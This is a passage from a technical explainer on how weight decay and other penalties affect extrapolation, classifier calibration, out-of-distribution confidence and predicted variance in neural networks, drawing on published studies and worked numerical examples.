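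This matters when new measurements contain noise, which usually points mostly in the unused directions. Let the noise in each measurement have standard deviation σ, and let the signals have d numbers, of which the network sees m measurements, and lie in s dimensions. Ignoring constant factors and the error in fitting the data, Laus and colleagues proved that the noise adds an error of about σ√s with weight decay, and at least

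$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{d(m-s)}{m}} - \sqrt{s}\right)$$

without it. For d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5, these are 2.2σ and 11.5σ. In experiments with the same dimensions, weight decay made the networks much less sensitive to noise. It also helped a network with a ReLU layer whose training signals came from three such subspaces.

Zero is the right response here because noise in the unused directions contains no information about the signal. If a new signal had a real component outside the training subspace, the network would remove most of that component too. The number of training steps the theorem requires grows in proportion to 1/λ, so a weaker penalty gives a better fit but takes longer to suppress the unused directions.

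### Why validation data cannot settle λ

The usual way to choose λ is to train networks with several values and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data. This works for inputs like the validation data, but it cannot determine which λ is best elsewhere.

Suppose two possible true functions agree throughout the training region but differ by Δ at some input outside it. Both produce the same training and validation data, so any selection procedure that uses only those data gives the same λ and the same prediction in both cases. That prediction is wrong by at least Δ/2 for at least one of the two functions. The two true functions in the table differ by 27 at x = 10, so no choice of λ can keep the error there below 13.5 for both.

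Validation can still correct for noise. Suppose the true value at x = 1 is 2 and noise raised the observed target to 3. Many new measurements at x = 1 would favour λ = 1, which gives a slope of 2 and a prediction of 20 at x = 10. That prediction is correct if the true function is 2x, but still 18 too high if the function levels off at 2, and the validation data would look the same in both cases.

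The polynomial test in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* used validation inputs from between −1 and 1, the same range as the training inputs, so they could not show which width or learning rate would work best between 1 and 2.

Holding out a whole block of inputs gives more relevant evidence, but the result depends on which block is held out. In the sine experiments, holding out the middle three points would suggest that the network predicts well where it has no data, while holding out the last three would suggest that it predicts badly. A value of λ that works well in a gap between training points may therefore work poorly beyond the range of the data.

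### Neural regression collapse

Too much weight decay can also damage predictions for familiar inputs. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that predict several numbers at once, such as the forces at a robot's joints. As weight decay increased, the outputs of the last hidden layer (the features) came to lie almost entirely in a subspace with only as many dimensions as there were targets, which is called neural regression collapse.

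The main robot experiments used MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 to 512 ReLU units, trained by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 or 20,000 examples. Weight decay ranged from 0 to 0.03 on most of the robot datasets. Other experiments predicted numbers derived from images. Each setting used one random seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

With stronger weight decay, the features often collapsed further, onto curved surfaces within the subspace. Andriopoulos and colleagues measured this using the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the features vary locally. The six targets for a simulated two-legged robot had an intrinsic dimension of 5.3, while the features of one collapsed network had only 3.6. Such features can't carry enough information to reproduce all the variation in the targets.

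Training error rose as weight decay increased and the intrinsic dimension of the features fell. What happened to the test error depended on the data:

- With plenty of data and little noise in the targets, test error rose along with training error, so weight decay brought no benefit.
- With few examples or noisy targets, test error was U-shaped. Some weight decay reduced overfitting, but too much removed useful information. The lowest error came when the features and targets had about the same intrinsic dimension.

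The threshold can be sharp. On data from a two-joint robot arm, raising weight decay by only 0.0002 could push a network past it.

A simplified model explains why some of the variation disappears completely. It treats the features as free numbers and penalises them along with the output weights. Let c be the product of the two penalty strengths, with the feature penalty averaged over the examples. If the targets have standard deviation r in some direction, the best predictions have standard deviation

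$$\max(0,\; r - \sqrt{c}).$$

As with the slope of the single unit, the penalty acts on two factors that the network multiplies, so it subtracts a fixed amount. At √c = 0.1, a direction with r = 1 keeps 90% of its variation, while one with r = 0.1 loses all of it. In the lost direction, the network predicts the average target for every input.

All these test errors came from held-out examples of the same datasets, so they do not measure error in gaps between the training data or beyond it. But one experiment also used the trained networks to control a simulated running robot. Performance was best at an intermediate intrinsic dimension, and networks with similar validation errors could perform very differently. One possible reason is that a controller's actions determine its next inputs, so small errors can lead it into situations that the training examples do not cover.

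## Weight decay and targeted penalties in trained classifiers

In regression, the loss stops falling once the network fits its targets. A classifier's usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network gets every training label right. Weight decay limits this growth and so lowers softmax confidence, but it shrinks the weights regardless of where the data are. Other penalties directly lower confidence on inputs unlike the training data.

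### Why cross-entropy rewards ever larger logits

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct class. With two classes it depends only on the margin m, which is the logit of the correct class minus the other logit:

$$\text{loss} = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\,\text{loss}}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If the network classifies every training point correctly, all the margins are positive, and doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, note that without weight decay the weights grow without bound in this case.

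The growth is slow. For example, a classifier with logit difference sx can be trained on two points, x = 1 in class 1 and x = −1 in class 2. If s starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, s reaches 4.6 after 1,000 steps, 6.9 after 10,000 and 9.2 after 100,000. Between step 1,000 and step 100,000, confidence at the training points rises from 99% to 99.99%, but the predicted labels don't change.

Overparameterised networks can usually separate their training data, even if some labels are ambiguous or wrong. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) followed a 110-layer image classifier during training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its cross-entropy on test images, which measures the quality of its predicted probabilities, got worse.

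*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that the weight norms of three kinds of network rose throughout training on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. With weight decay, the norms no longer rose steadily.

### Weight decay as a softmax temperature

To see where weight decay stops the growth, write the slope in the two-point example as a product of two weights, s = vw, as in a two-layer network. As in the earlier regression example, the cheapest weights for a slope s cost 2|s|, so the penalised loss is

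$$\log(1+e^{-s}) + 2\lambda s \qquad (s \ge 0).$$

The minimum is where 1/(1 + eˢ) = 2λ. The left-hand side is the probability of the wrong class at a training point, so confidence there is exactly 1 − 2λ:

| λ | Slope s | Confidence at the training points | Distance at which confidence reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.2 | 99.8% | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 98% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 80% | 3.3 |
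| 0.25 or more | 0 | 50% | never |

Raising λ a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, divides the first classifier's slope by only 4.5, which has the same effect as dividing its logits by a temperature of 4.5. At a larger but still finite λ, the slope reaches zero and the classifier no longer distinguishes the classes.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) describes weight decay as a temperature in general networks too. Unlike a temperature applied to an already trained network, however, weight decay can change the labels as well as the confidence. When the weights are large, only misclassified points contribute much to the loss, so training fits the class boundary mainly to them. When the weights are small, the loss is nearly linear in the margin and all points influence the boundary about equally. For a linear classifier, the boundary is then perpendicular to the line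 joining the two class means.

Tanay and Griffin compared two small digit classifiers, with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.1. Test error was 1.6% with the weaker decay and 1.2% with the stronger. At their learning rate of 0.0005, even a coefficient of 0.1 directly removes only 0.005% of each weight per step. The network with stronger decay was also harder to fool with small deliberate changes to the image. They had first set each network's temperature so that the median confidence was 95%, so a difference in the overall scale of the logits does not explain that result. In their experience, weight decay helped less in deeper models.

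Normalisation weakens the link between weights and logits. If a layer feeds into a normalising layer, halving its weights leaves the output unchanged, so shrinking them does not lower the logits, but it does make later gradient steps larger relative to the weights, which changes the course of training. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that this kind of change is why weight decay helps modern networks, even those without normalisation. In their image experiments, runs with the same λ but different learning rates ended with the same weight norm and training loss but different test errors. They measured errors rather than confidence, but their result is a reason not to infer a network's behaviour from the size of its weights.

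### Certainty at a greater distance

For two classes, confidence reaches p when the logit difference is log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 4.6 for 99%. If the difference grows with slope s from zero at the class boundary, the distance from the boundary is

$$\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}}{s}.$$

Confidence reaches 99% at a distance of 2.3 when the slope is 2, and at 9.2 when the slope is 0.5. By reducing the slope, weight decay therefore increases the distance at which the classifier becomes nearly certain. Any nonzero slope still produces near-certainty at a large enough distance, in line with the theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU classifiers.

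The limit on steepness described earlier gives a modest guarantee about how quickly confidence can rise. If a two-layer ReLU network outputs the logit difference and its squared weights, excluding biases, sum to S, the output's slope is at most S/2 in any direction. When S is 4, confidence can rise from 50% to 99% only over a distance of at least 2.3 units in input space. When S is 1, the same rise requires at least 9.2 units.

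Like a higher temperature, a smaller slope also lowers confidence near the data. In the middle of the earlier example's right-hand cluster, confidence is 98% with a slope of 2 but only 73% with a slope of 0.5. Yet the classifier with the smaller slope is still 99% confident at x = 9.2, more than six units past the last training point.

### Calibration and accuracy on familiar inputs

The best-known measurements of weight decay and calibration come from image classifiers of 2017 to 2020. The networks tested by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues were strongly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a small five-layer one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues also varied the weight decay of a network like the larger one and found that calibration kept improving well past the setting with the best accuracy. It worsened slightly only at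 the strongest decay, possibly because that interfered with training.

Fitting a temperature on held-out images reduced the calibration error of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Most of its miscalibration therefore came from the scale of its logits, which weight decay also changes.

Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, found a narrower useful range. They started from the usual weight decay of 0.0001 for a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier:

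- Up to 0.001, stronger decay improved calibration and the likelihood of the test labels.
- Above 0.001, further gains in calibration came at the expense of accuracy.
- At 0.003 and above, all the weights collapsed to zero during training, in one case at about epoch 50.

Even at 0.001, the logits were much larger than a fitted temperature would have made them. None of the settings tested gave logits of the right size without harming the classifier.

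Joo and Chung had more success with penalties on the logits themselves. In a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a penalty on the squared logits reduced the calibration error from 14.0% to 5.5% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%. The typical size of the logits fell by three quarters. Logits can shrink without smaller weights, since across their penalties the overall size of the weights often increased and never fell by more than 2%.

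A low calibration error doesn't show that a penalty is good. If the weights collapse to zero, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of 10%. On a balanced test set its accuracy is also 10%, so its calibration error is zero. Calibration results should therefore include accuracy.

Theory also predicts that a penalty can be too strong. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) analyses logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns one weighted sum into a probability. As the L2 penalty increases, the classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident. Choosing the penalty strength λ to minimise cross-entropy on new data gives better calibration than choosing it to minimise classification error. The confidence at individual inputs is not necessarily closer to the true probability, however, because calibration averages over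 inputs and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Newer work suggests that the best weight decay setting depends on the task and on how people will use the model. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) tuned weight decay for either single networks or whole ensembles on image, graph, tabular and text classification. This choice mainly affected calibration, and the effects were less clear than those of tuning the temperature or training length.

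### Whether overparameterisation is the cause

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that making a network deeper or wider tended to reduce its classification error but substantially increased its calibration error. This fits the idea that spare parameters cause overconfidence, because a larger network can separate its training data more easily and then keep raising its confidence. The researchers say they cannot claim causality.

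Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, showed that a classifier can be overconfident without being overparameterised. They studied logistic regression without a penalty, with d weights and n training examples, where n is much larger than d. The labels came from a true model of the same form, so the classifier was correctly specified. They proved that it is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The proof applies in the limit where d and n grow together, but simulations with 100 weights and 400 to 10,000 examples closely matched the result.

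The reason is that estimated weights have errors in both length and direction. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the estimated ones and θ the angle between them. With Gaussian inputs, when the classifier gives class 1 a probability p, the true probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \lVert w^*\rVert \sin\theta\; Z\right)\right],$$

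where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and Z is a standard normal number.

Suppose w* has length 1 and ŵ has the right length but is 30 degrees off. When the classifier is 90% confident, it is right about 86% of the time. If ŵ is also 20% too long, the classifier is right about 82% of the time at the same confidence. Shortening ŵ to 83% of the true length would restore calibration at 90% confidence, even though its direction is still wrong. An L2 penalty can therefore help by making the weights shorter than the true ones. Bai and colleagues expect a penalty to reduce calibration error in general, provided it doesn't turn ŵ too far from w*.

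They also tested logistic regression on five classes of CIFAR-10, with 25,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. The classifier was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels drawn from a logistic regression model. They also constructed a replacement for the sigmoid that makes the classifier slightly underconfident, though only for probabilities between about 50% and 51%, which shows that overconfidence is not mathematically necessary.

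Adding parameters can make calibration worse or better. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, analysed a network with a fixed random hidden layer and an L2 penalty on its output weights. When they chose the best penalty for each number of hidden units, the calibration error followed a pattern like double descent, in which error rises to a peak as a model grows and then falls.

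All these results concern inputs from the training distribution. Far from the data, the confidence of logistic regression approaches 100% along almost every ray, because its logit is a linear function of the input. More data does not change this, because the estimate then approaches w*, which also has a non-zero slope. A model therefore does not need spare parameters to be nearly certain far from the data. It is enough that its logits keep growing and pass through a softmax or sigmoid. This near-certainty is justified if the true probabilities follow the same formula there.

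### Evidence on unfamiliar inputs

Hein and colleagues say weight decay is well known to reduce overconfidence, and they used a decay of 0.0005 in all their classifiers. The baseline network trained on CIFAR-10 still had an average confidence of 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. They trained no network without weight decay, so the experiment does not show how much the decay helped.

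Joo and Chung trained networks on CIFAR-100 and tested them on the same house-number images. Penalising the logits raised a detection score (higher is better) from 16 to between 31 and 56. An ensemble of five networks scored 28. The score uses fixed confidence thresholds, so lower confidence on all inputs could explain part of the gain. These results are for penalties on the outputs and do not carry over to weight decay.

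Weight decay can also affect which rule a network applies to unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small transformers trained on a task where several rules fit the training distribution. With weight decay, all one-layer models learned to compare symbol counts. Without it, 18 of 30 learned a rule based on the first symbol, which was right on only about 55% of the out-of-distribution test. Weight decay made the models behave more alike on that test and often made them more accurate, but the experiment did not measure their confidence.

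*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the calibration of some newer model families worsened so slowly under distribution shift that their loss of accuracy probably mattered more. The inputs in those tests still had correct labels, unlike the house numbers.

### Penalising confidence where there are no data

Weight decay shrinks useful weights along with those that cause overconfidence. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tries to adjust the two groups separately by correcting one component of an average of saved weights. A more direct approach is to choose inputs that belong to no class and penalise high confidence on them.

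Hein and colleagues proposed two such penalties for images. The simpler one, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to every batch. Half of them are training images with shuffled pixels and half are uniform random noise. A blur gives them smoother structure, and a rescaling restores their contrast. If p_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k, the loss is

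$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \rho\; \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\Big],$$

where Z is a random noise image and ρ sets the strength of the new penalty. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the average logarithm of the confidence on noise, which is lowest when all classes have the same probability. Hein and colleagues set ρ to 1, so half of each batch was noise.

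Low confidence at the sampled noise images doesn't guarantee low confidence at images close to them. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches around each one:

1. Draw a noise image Z as in CEDA.
2. Search for the image u that gives the highest confidence while changing no pixel by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search takes 40 gradient steps of size 0.0075.
3. Replace the penalty at Z with the penalty at u, and update the weights to reduce the total loss.

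The second term of the loss becomes

$$\rho\; \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\lVert u-Z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big].$$

The results for CIFAR-10 show the average confidence on several kinds of image. All three networks used the weight decay of 0.0005:

| | Weight decay only | With CEDA | With ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| Confidence on CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
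| On house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| On CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| On photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| On noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| On noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Both penalties reduced confidence on noise to 10%, the minimum for ten classes, without making the classifier worse on familiar images. Only ACET also worked on noise altered to raise confidence. Both penalties also reduced confidence on house numbers, but they barely changed it on photographs of other objects, which resemble noise much less.

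The effect on confidence depended on the training set. For a network trained on house numbers, average confidence on images of classrooms fell from 72% to 36% with CEDA and to 15% with ACET. For a digit classifier, average confidence on handwritten letters, which look much like digits, fell only from 82% to 79% with CEDA and to 75% with ACET. The digit classifier's test error rose from 0.51% to 0.74% with CEDA and to 0.66% with ACET. On CIFAR-100, test error rose from 32.0% to 32.7% with CEDA and to 32.2% with ACET.

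### Why training on outliers leaves the far-away limit

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. On CIFAR-10, the median factor needed was 8.1 for the baseline and 45.3 for ACET. On CIFAR-100, it was 9.9 for both. For the ACET digit classifier, it was about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is finite but puts the input far outside the range of real images.

ACET did reduce overconfidence within the range of valid images. When Hein and colleagues brought the enlarged pixel values back to between 0 and 1, the baselines were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. With ACET, the share was zero for digits and CIFAR-100, 3.4% for CIFAR-10, and 50.2% for house numbers.

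*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, by Rashid and colleagues, examines why training on outliers does not remove the limit. The theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies, because it covers a ReLU network however it was trained. In the two-cluster example, training on outliers between x = 4 and x = 6 could flatten the network's logit difference there. But if a slope of even 0.01 remained beyond the network's last kink, confidence would reach 99% within about 460 units.

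Batch normalisation, which rescales hidden values using statistics from the training data, doesn't prevent this either. Rashid and colleagues point out that it bounds the logits on the training set but not on distant inputs.

Their remedy, called PreLoad, is the extra class mentioned earlier. Let G(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits are weighted sums of G(x), while the logit of the extra class is

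$$a_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j u_j\, G_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad u_j > 0.$$

Far from the data, G(x) normally grows in proportion to distance, so the squared terms make the extra logit the largest. Training uses the usual examples for the original classes and 300,000 unrelated images for the extra class.

Rashid and colleagues compared PreLoad with several other methods. For each one, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured what share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepted. The following results are for CIFAR-10, so lower numbers are better:

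| Method | Noise scaled up 10,000 times | Ordinary unfamiliar images and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with a linear logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| Density model of the hidden features | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

Outlier Exposure trains the network to assign equal probability to every class when shown unrelated images. It greatly improved detection of ordinary unfamiliar images but made no difference far from the training data. The density model, which measures how typical the hidden features are, worked better far from the training data than on ordinary unfamiliar images. Success in one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of success in the other.

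The extra class with a linear logit sometimes worked far from the training data, because its slope can be the largest along a ray. Its average over five runs was 20%, with an error bar of 20 percentage points. One complete failure and four perfect runs would give the same figures.

PreLoad guarantees that the extra class takes over in the limit, but not at what distance. Suppose the ordinary logits are x and −x, and the extra logit is 0.1x² − 3. At x = 10, the extra class gets only about 5% probability, so the network is still 95% confident in class 1. The extra class overtakes it at about x = 12.4. A larger coefficient would bring this point closer, but could also make the network assign inputs inside the training clusters to the extra class. The images used to train the extra class therefore still matter for inputs at moderate distances.

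## Networks that predict their own error bars

A regression network can have a second output that predicts the variance of the noise at each input. An overparameterised network can lower its training loss without limit by shrinking this variance towards zero at the training points. L2 penalties can counteract this, but they add nothing that makes the error bars wide where there are no data.

### Why the predicted variance collapses

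For one training point with target y, let r = y − μ be the error of the predicted mean and v the predicted variance. In this notation, the Gaussian loss given earlier and its derivatives are

$$\ell = \tfrac12\log v + \frac{r^2}{2v}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{v - r^2}{2v^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{r}{v}.$$

For a fixed error, the loss is lowest at v = r², which is sensible as long as the errors reflect the noise. But an overparameterised mean can pass through every target, noise included. Then r = 0 and only ½ log v remains. The loss falls by 2.3 each time the error bar √v becomes ten times narrower, so it has no lower bound. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, point out that a single exactly fitted point is enough, if the network is flexible enough to change its variance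 there without changing it much nearby. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the noise level varies with the input.)

Error bars that are too small increase the loss on new data. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the error bar has shrunk to 0.001. Even if the predicted mean is exactly right, new observations typically lie 100 error bars away from it, and the average loss is about 5,000, compared with −1.8 for the correct error bar.

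In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) saw this collapse in networks trained on 110,000 small molecules. For one molecular energy, the average loss on test molecules was 281. Multiplying all the predicted variances by a single constant, fitted on held-out molecules, lowered it to −1.9. The networks had often ranked the molecules correctly by uncertainty but got the scale badly wrong. Training used a weight decay of 0.01, which did not prevent the collapse. On two tabular datasets, rescaling made little difference, probably because training stopped before the networks fitted every target.

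### What the variance output does where there are no data

The loss constrains the variance, like the mean, only at the training points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) describes this as an under-appreciated detail and keeps the predicted variance between its lowest and highest values on the training data. That prevents absurd values, but it also prevents any error bar from being wider than the widest one on the training data, however far away the input is.

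Without such limits, a ReLU network's raw variance output t eventually follows a straight line, as its mean does. A variance must be positive, so the network passes t through an exponential or through the softplus function, log(1 + eᵗ). Some networks predict the precision, 1/σ², instead. The choice determines what happens far away:

| Final step | Variance if t keeps rising | Variance if t keeps falling |
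|---|---|---|
| σ² = exp(t) | Grows exponentially | Shrinks exponentially |
| σ² = softplus(t) | Grows in proportion to distance | Shrinks exponentially |
| 1/σ² = softplus(t) | Shrinks in proportion to 1/distance | Grows exponentially |

Whether t rises or falls can depend on the noise near the edge of the data. Suppose the noise's standard deviation falls from 0.2 at x = 1 to 0.1 at x = 3, and a network with an exponential output continues that trend. Its error bar at x = 10 is then 0.009. If the noise rises from 0.1 to 0.2 instead, the error bar there is 2.3. In both cases, if the mean is that of the earlier network that learned x² up to x = 3, it is wrong by 49 at x = 10.

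If the noise is equal at both edges of a gap in the training data and the variance output has no kinks in between, the error bar is as narrow in the middle as at the edges. Jordahn and colleagues contrast this with classification, where a smooth classifier has to pass through 50% confidence between classes. A regression network's mean and variance are separate functions, so the network can stay certain across the gap even if its mean is smooth.

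Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, tested such a network on noisy observations of x sin x between 0 and 10. The network's predicted mean was almost perfect inside that range, but its error bars were much too narrow there and did not widen outside it. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) calls the behaviour of predicted uncertainties outside the data "seemingly arbitrary".

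Detlefsen and colleagues' remedy includes distance in the formula:

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \big(1-\nu(\delta)\big)\,\sigma^2(x) + \nu(\delta)\,\eta.$$

Here δ is the distance from x to the nearest of several points that represent the training data, and ν rises from almost 0 to 1 as δ grows. Far from the data, the variance therefore approaches η, which the user chooses and the network doesn't learn. Of the six methods compared on the toy problem, only the full method captured the changing noise, had wide enough error bars inside the data and widened them outside.

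### Separate penalties on the mean and the variance

Wong-Toi and colleagues used one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the precision, with weights φ. Each had its own L2 penalty:

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \frac1N\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \lambda_\mu \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_\sigma \lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

To cover all combinations of strengths, they rewrote the two penalties using numbers ρ and γ between 0 and 1:

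$$\lambda_\mu = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\gamma, \qquad \lambda_\sigma = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,(1-\gamma).$$

A ρ close to 1 means almost no penalty, and γ is the share of the total penalty that falls on the mean. Across this square of settings, they found five kinds of solution:

| Penalties | Predicted mean | Predicted error bars |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both | Constant | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the precision | Constant | Adapt to the errors of the constant mean |
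| Very weak on the mean | Passes through nearly every target | Almost vanish |
| Moderate on the mean, very weak on the precision | Does not overfit | Match the error at each training point |
| A fairly narrow range in between | Follows the main trend | Follow changes in the noise |

To check that these regimes did not depend on a particular architecture, they replaced the networks with two smooth functions, an approach borrowed from field theory in physics. Weights no longer exist in this model, so it penalises slopes instead:

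$$\int p(x)\Big\{\rho\big[\tfrac12\Lambda r^2 - \tfrac12\log\Lambda\big] + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma\lVert\nabla\mu\rVert^2 + (1-\gamma)\lVert\nabla\Lambda\rVert^2\big]\Big\}\,dx,$$

where Λ is the predicted precision and p(x) is the density of the inputs. Solving this numerically on a grid gave the same regimes in a similar arrangement.

The extended version, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), proves that the objective has no lower bound if either penalty is zero. The proof sets the mean equal to every target and the precision equal to a constant C, then lets C grow without limit. But the same construction works with both penalties in place, because the mean's penalty stays finite and a constant precision has no slope to penalise. The paper's proof that a solution exists therefore assumes an upper limit on the precision.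 In a real network with a softplus output, an L2 penalty on the precision network does provide a lower bound if it includes the biases, because the penalty eventually grows faster than log C.

### How a weak penalty can turn signal into noise

Wong-Toi and colleagues report that even the "tiniest amount of regularization" on the mean network can make a constant mean the preferred solution. If the precision is unpenalised, this happens because the network can make the loss arbitrarily low with a constant mean that passes exactly through one target, by assigning that point an enormous precision. Bending the mean would only add to the penalty.

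A model with only a slope and one shared variance also shows the effect. Half of a large dataset lies at x = 1 with targets around 2, and the other half at x = −1 with targets around −2. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the mean is ax, the best variance for a given slope is (2 − a)² + 0.01, so apart from a constant the penalised loss is

$$\tfrac12\log\big((2-a)^2 + 0.01\big) + \lambda a^2.$$

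As λ rises from 0 to 0.73, the best slope falls only from 2 to 1.97. At a slightly larger λ, the slope drops to 0.44 and the error bar widens from 0.1 to 1.6, so the model now fits most of the signal as noise. With the error bar fixed at the correct 0.1, the slope would still be 1.97 at this λ, and lowering it to 0.44 would take a λ of about 180.

The difference comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to the mean, −r/v, where r is the error and v is the predicted variance. With a fixed variance, larger errors produce larger gradients. If the variance adapts to r², the gradient has size 1/|r|, so the worst-fitted points affect the mean least. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) also notes that a large predicted variance directly suppresses updates to the mean.

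Between λ of about 0.5 and 1.3, the steep and shallow slopes are both local minima, so the outcome of gradient descent can depend on where it starts. Wong-Toi and colleagues saw this dependence when they trained networks with identical penalties but different random starting weights. Some runs overfitted and others underfitted, while their field theory gave nearly the same solution every time.

The transitions were also sharper in the networks than in the field theory. The steepness of the mean changed abruptly between the constant and overfitted regimes, though the mean's test error changed more gradually. These comparisons were read from heat maps and curves, without measuring the width of each transition.

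Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, found a related effect by changing only the variance penalty. They trained the mean and variance together from the start, on data that followed x² between −1 and 1 with noise that grew towards both ends. With the strongest penalty, the network could not learn how the noise varied. With the next strongest, it learned both the mean and the variance. With a weaker penalty, it widened the error bars on the right instead of learning the curve there, and with no penalty it failed to learn the mean at all. Training the mean alone first prevented a similar failure on a sine wave, but Wong-Toi and colleagues also trained the mean first and still found all five regimes.

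### Choosing the two strengths

A full search needs a grid of both strengths. Wong-Toi and colleagues propose searching only the diagonal γ = 1 − ρ, which in their phase diagram always crosses the well-behaved range. On this line the penalties are

$$\lambda_\mu = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{\rho}, \qquad \lambda_\sigma = 1-\rho.$$

At ρ = 0.5, the penalties on the mean and precision networks are both 0.5. At ρ = 0.99, they are about 0.0001 and 0.01, so when the total penalty is weak, most of it falls on the precision network.

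Sluijterman and colleagues argue for using different L2 strengths for the mean and the variance, because noise is often more uniform than the signal, and a function that hardly varies needs a strong penalty. They reason from linear regression, where the best L2 penalty is inversely proportional to the average squared size of the true coefficients. They choose both strengths by cross-validation, using the likelihood of the held-out points.

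Wong-Toi and colleagues instead find two points on the diagonal. One minimises the squared error of the mean, and the other minimises the squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute error. They then use the midpoint between the two on a logit scale. According to the appendix, they chose these points using the training data, which is a weakness because a mean that passes through every target has the lowest training error.

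They tested the method on simulated data, four standard datasets and a climate simulation. The results are averages over six runs on test data:

| Dataset | Training points | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the error bars | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated sine | 64 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Concrete | 687 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Housing | 337 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
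| Power | 6,379 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.22 |
| Yacht | 204 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.30 |
| Solar flux | 10,091,520 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

β-NLL is a method that gives points with a large predicted variance more weight in the loss. Compared with it, the diagonal search had a lower error in the predicted mean on the concrete data (0.11 against 0.55) and solar flux (0.29 against 0.38), but a much higher error on housing (1.22 against 0.32). The housing targets have a variance of 1, so always predicting their average would have given a lower error than the diagonal search did.

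The error bars are more doubtful than the paper suggests. On the sine, power and yacht data, the two squared errors are almost equal, as they would be if all the error bars were close to zero. The calibration errors also suggest this. On the usual definition for regression, which compares predicted quantiles with the share of targets below them, error bars of zero width score 0.25 if half the targets lie on each side of the mean. An ensemble of six networks trained without this search scored 0.03 on power and 0.05 on yacht. With the chosen settings, the error bars may therefore have collapsed, which the search was meant to prevent.

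### Fitting the variance on held-out data

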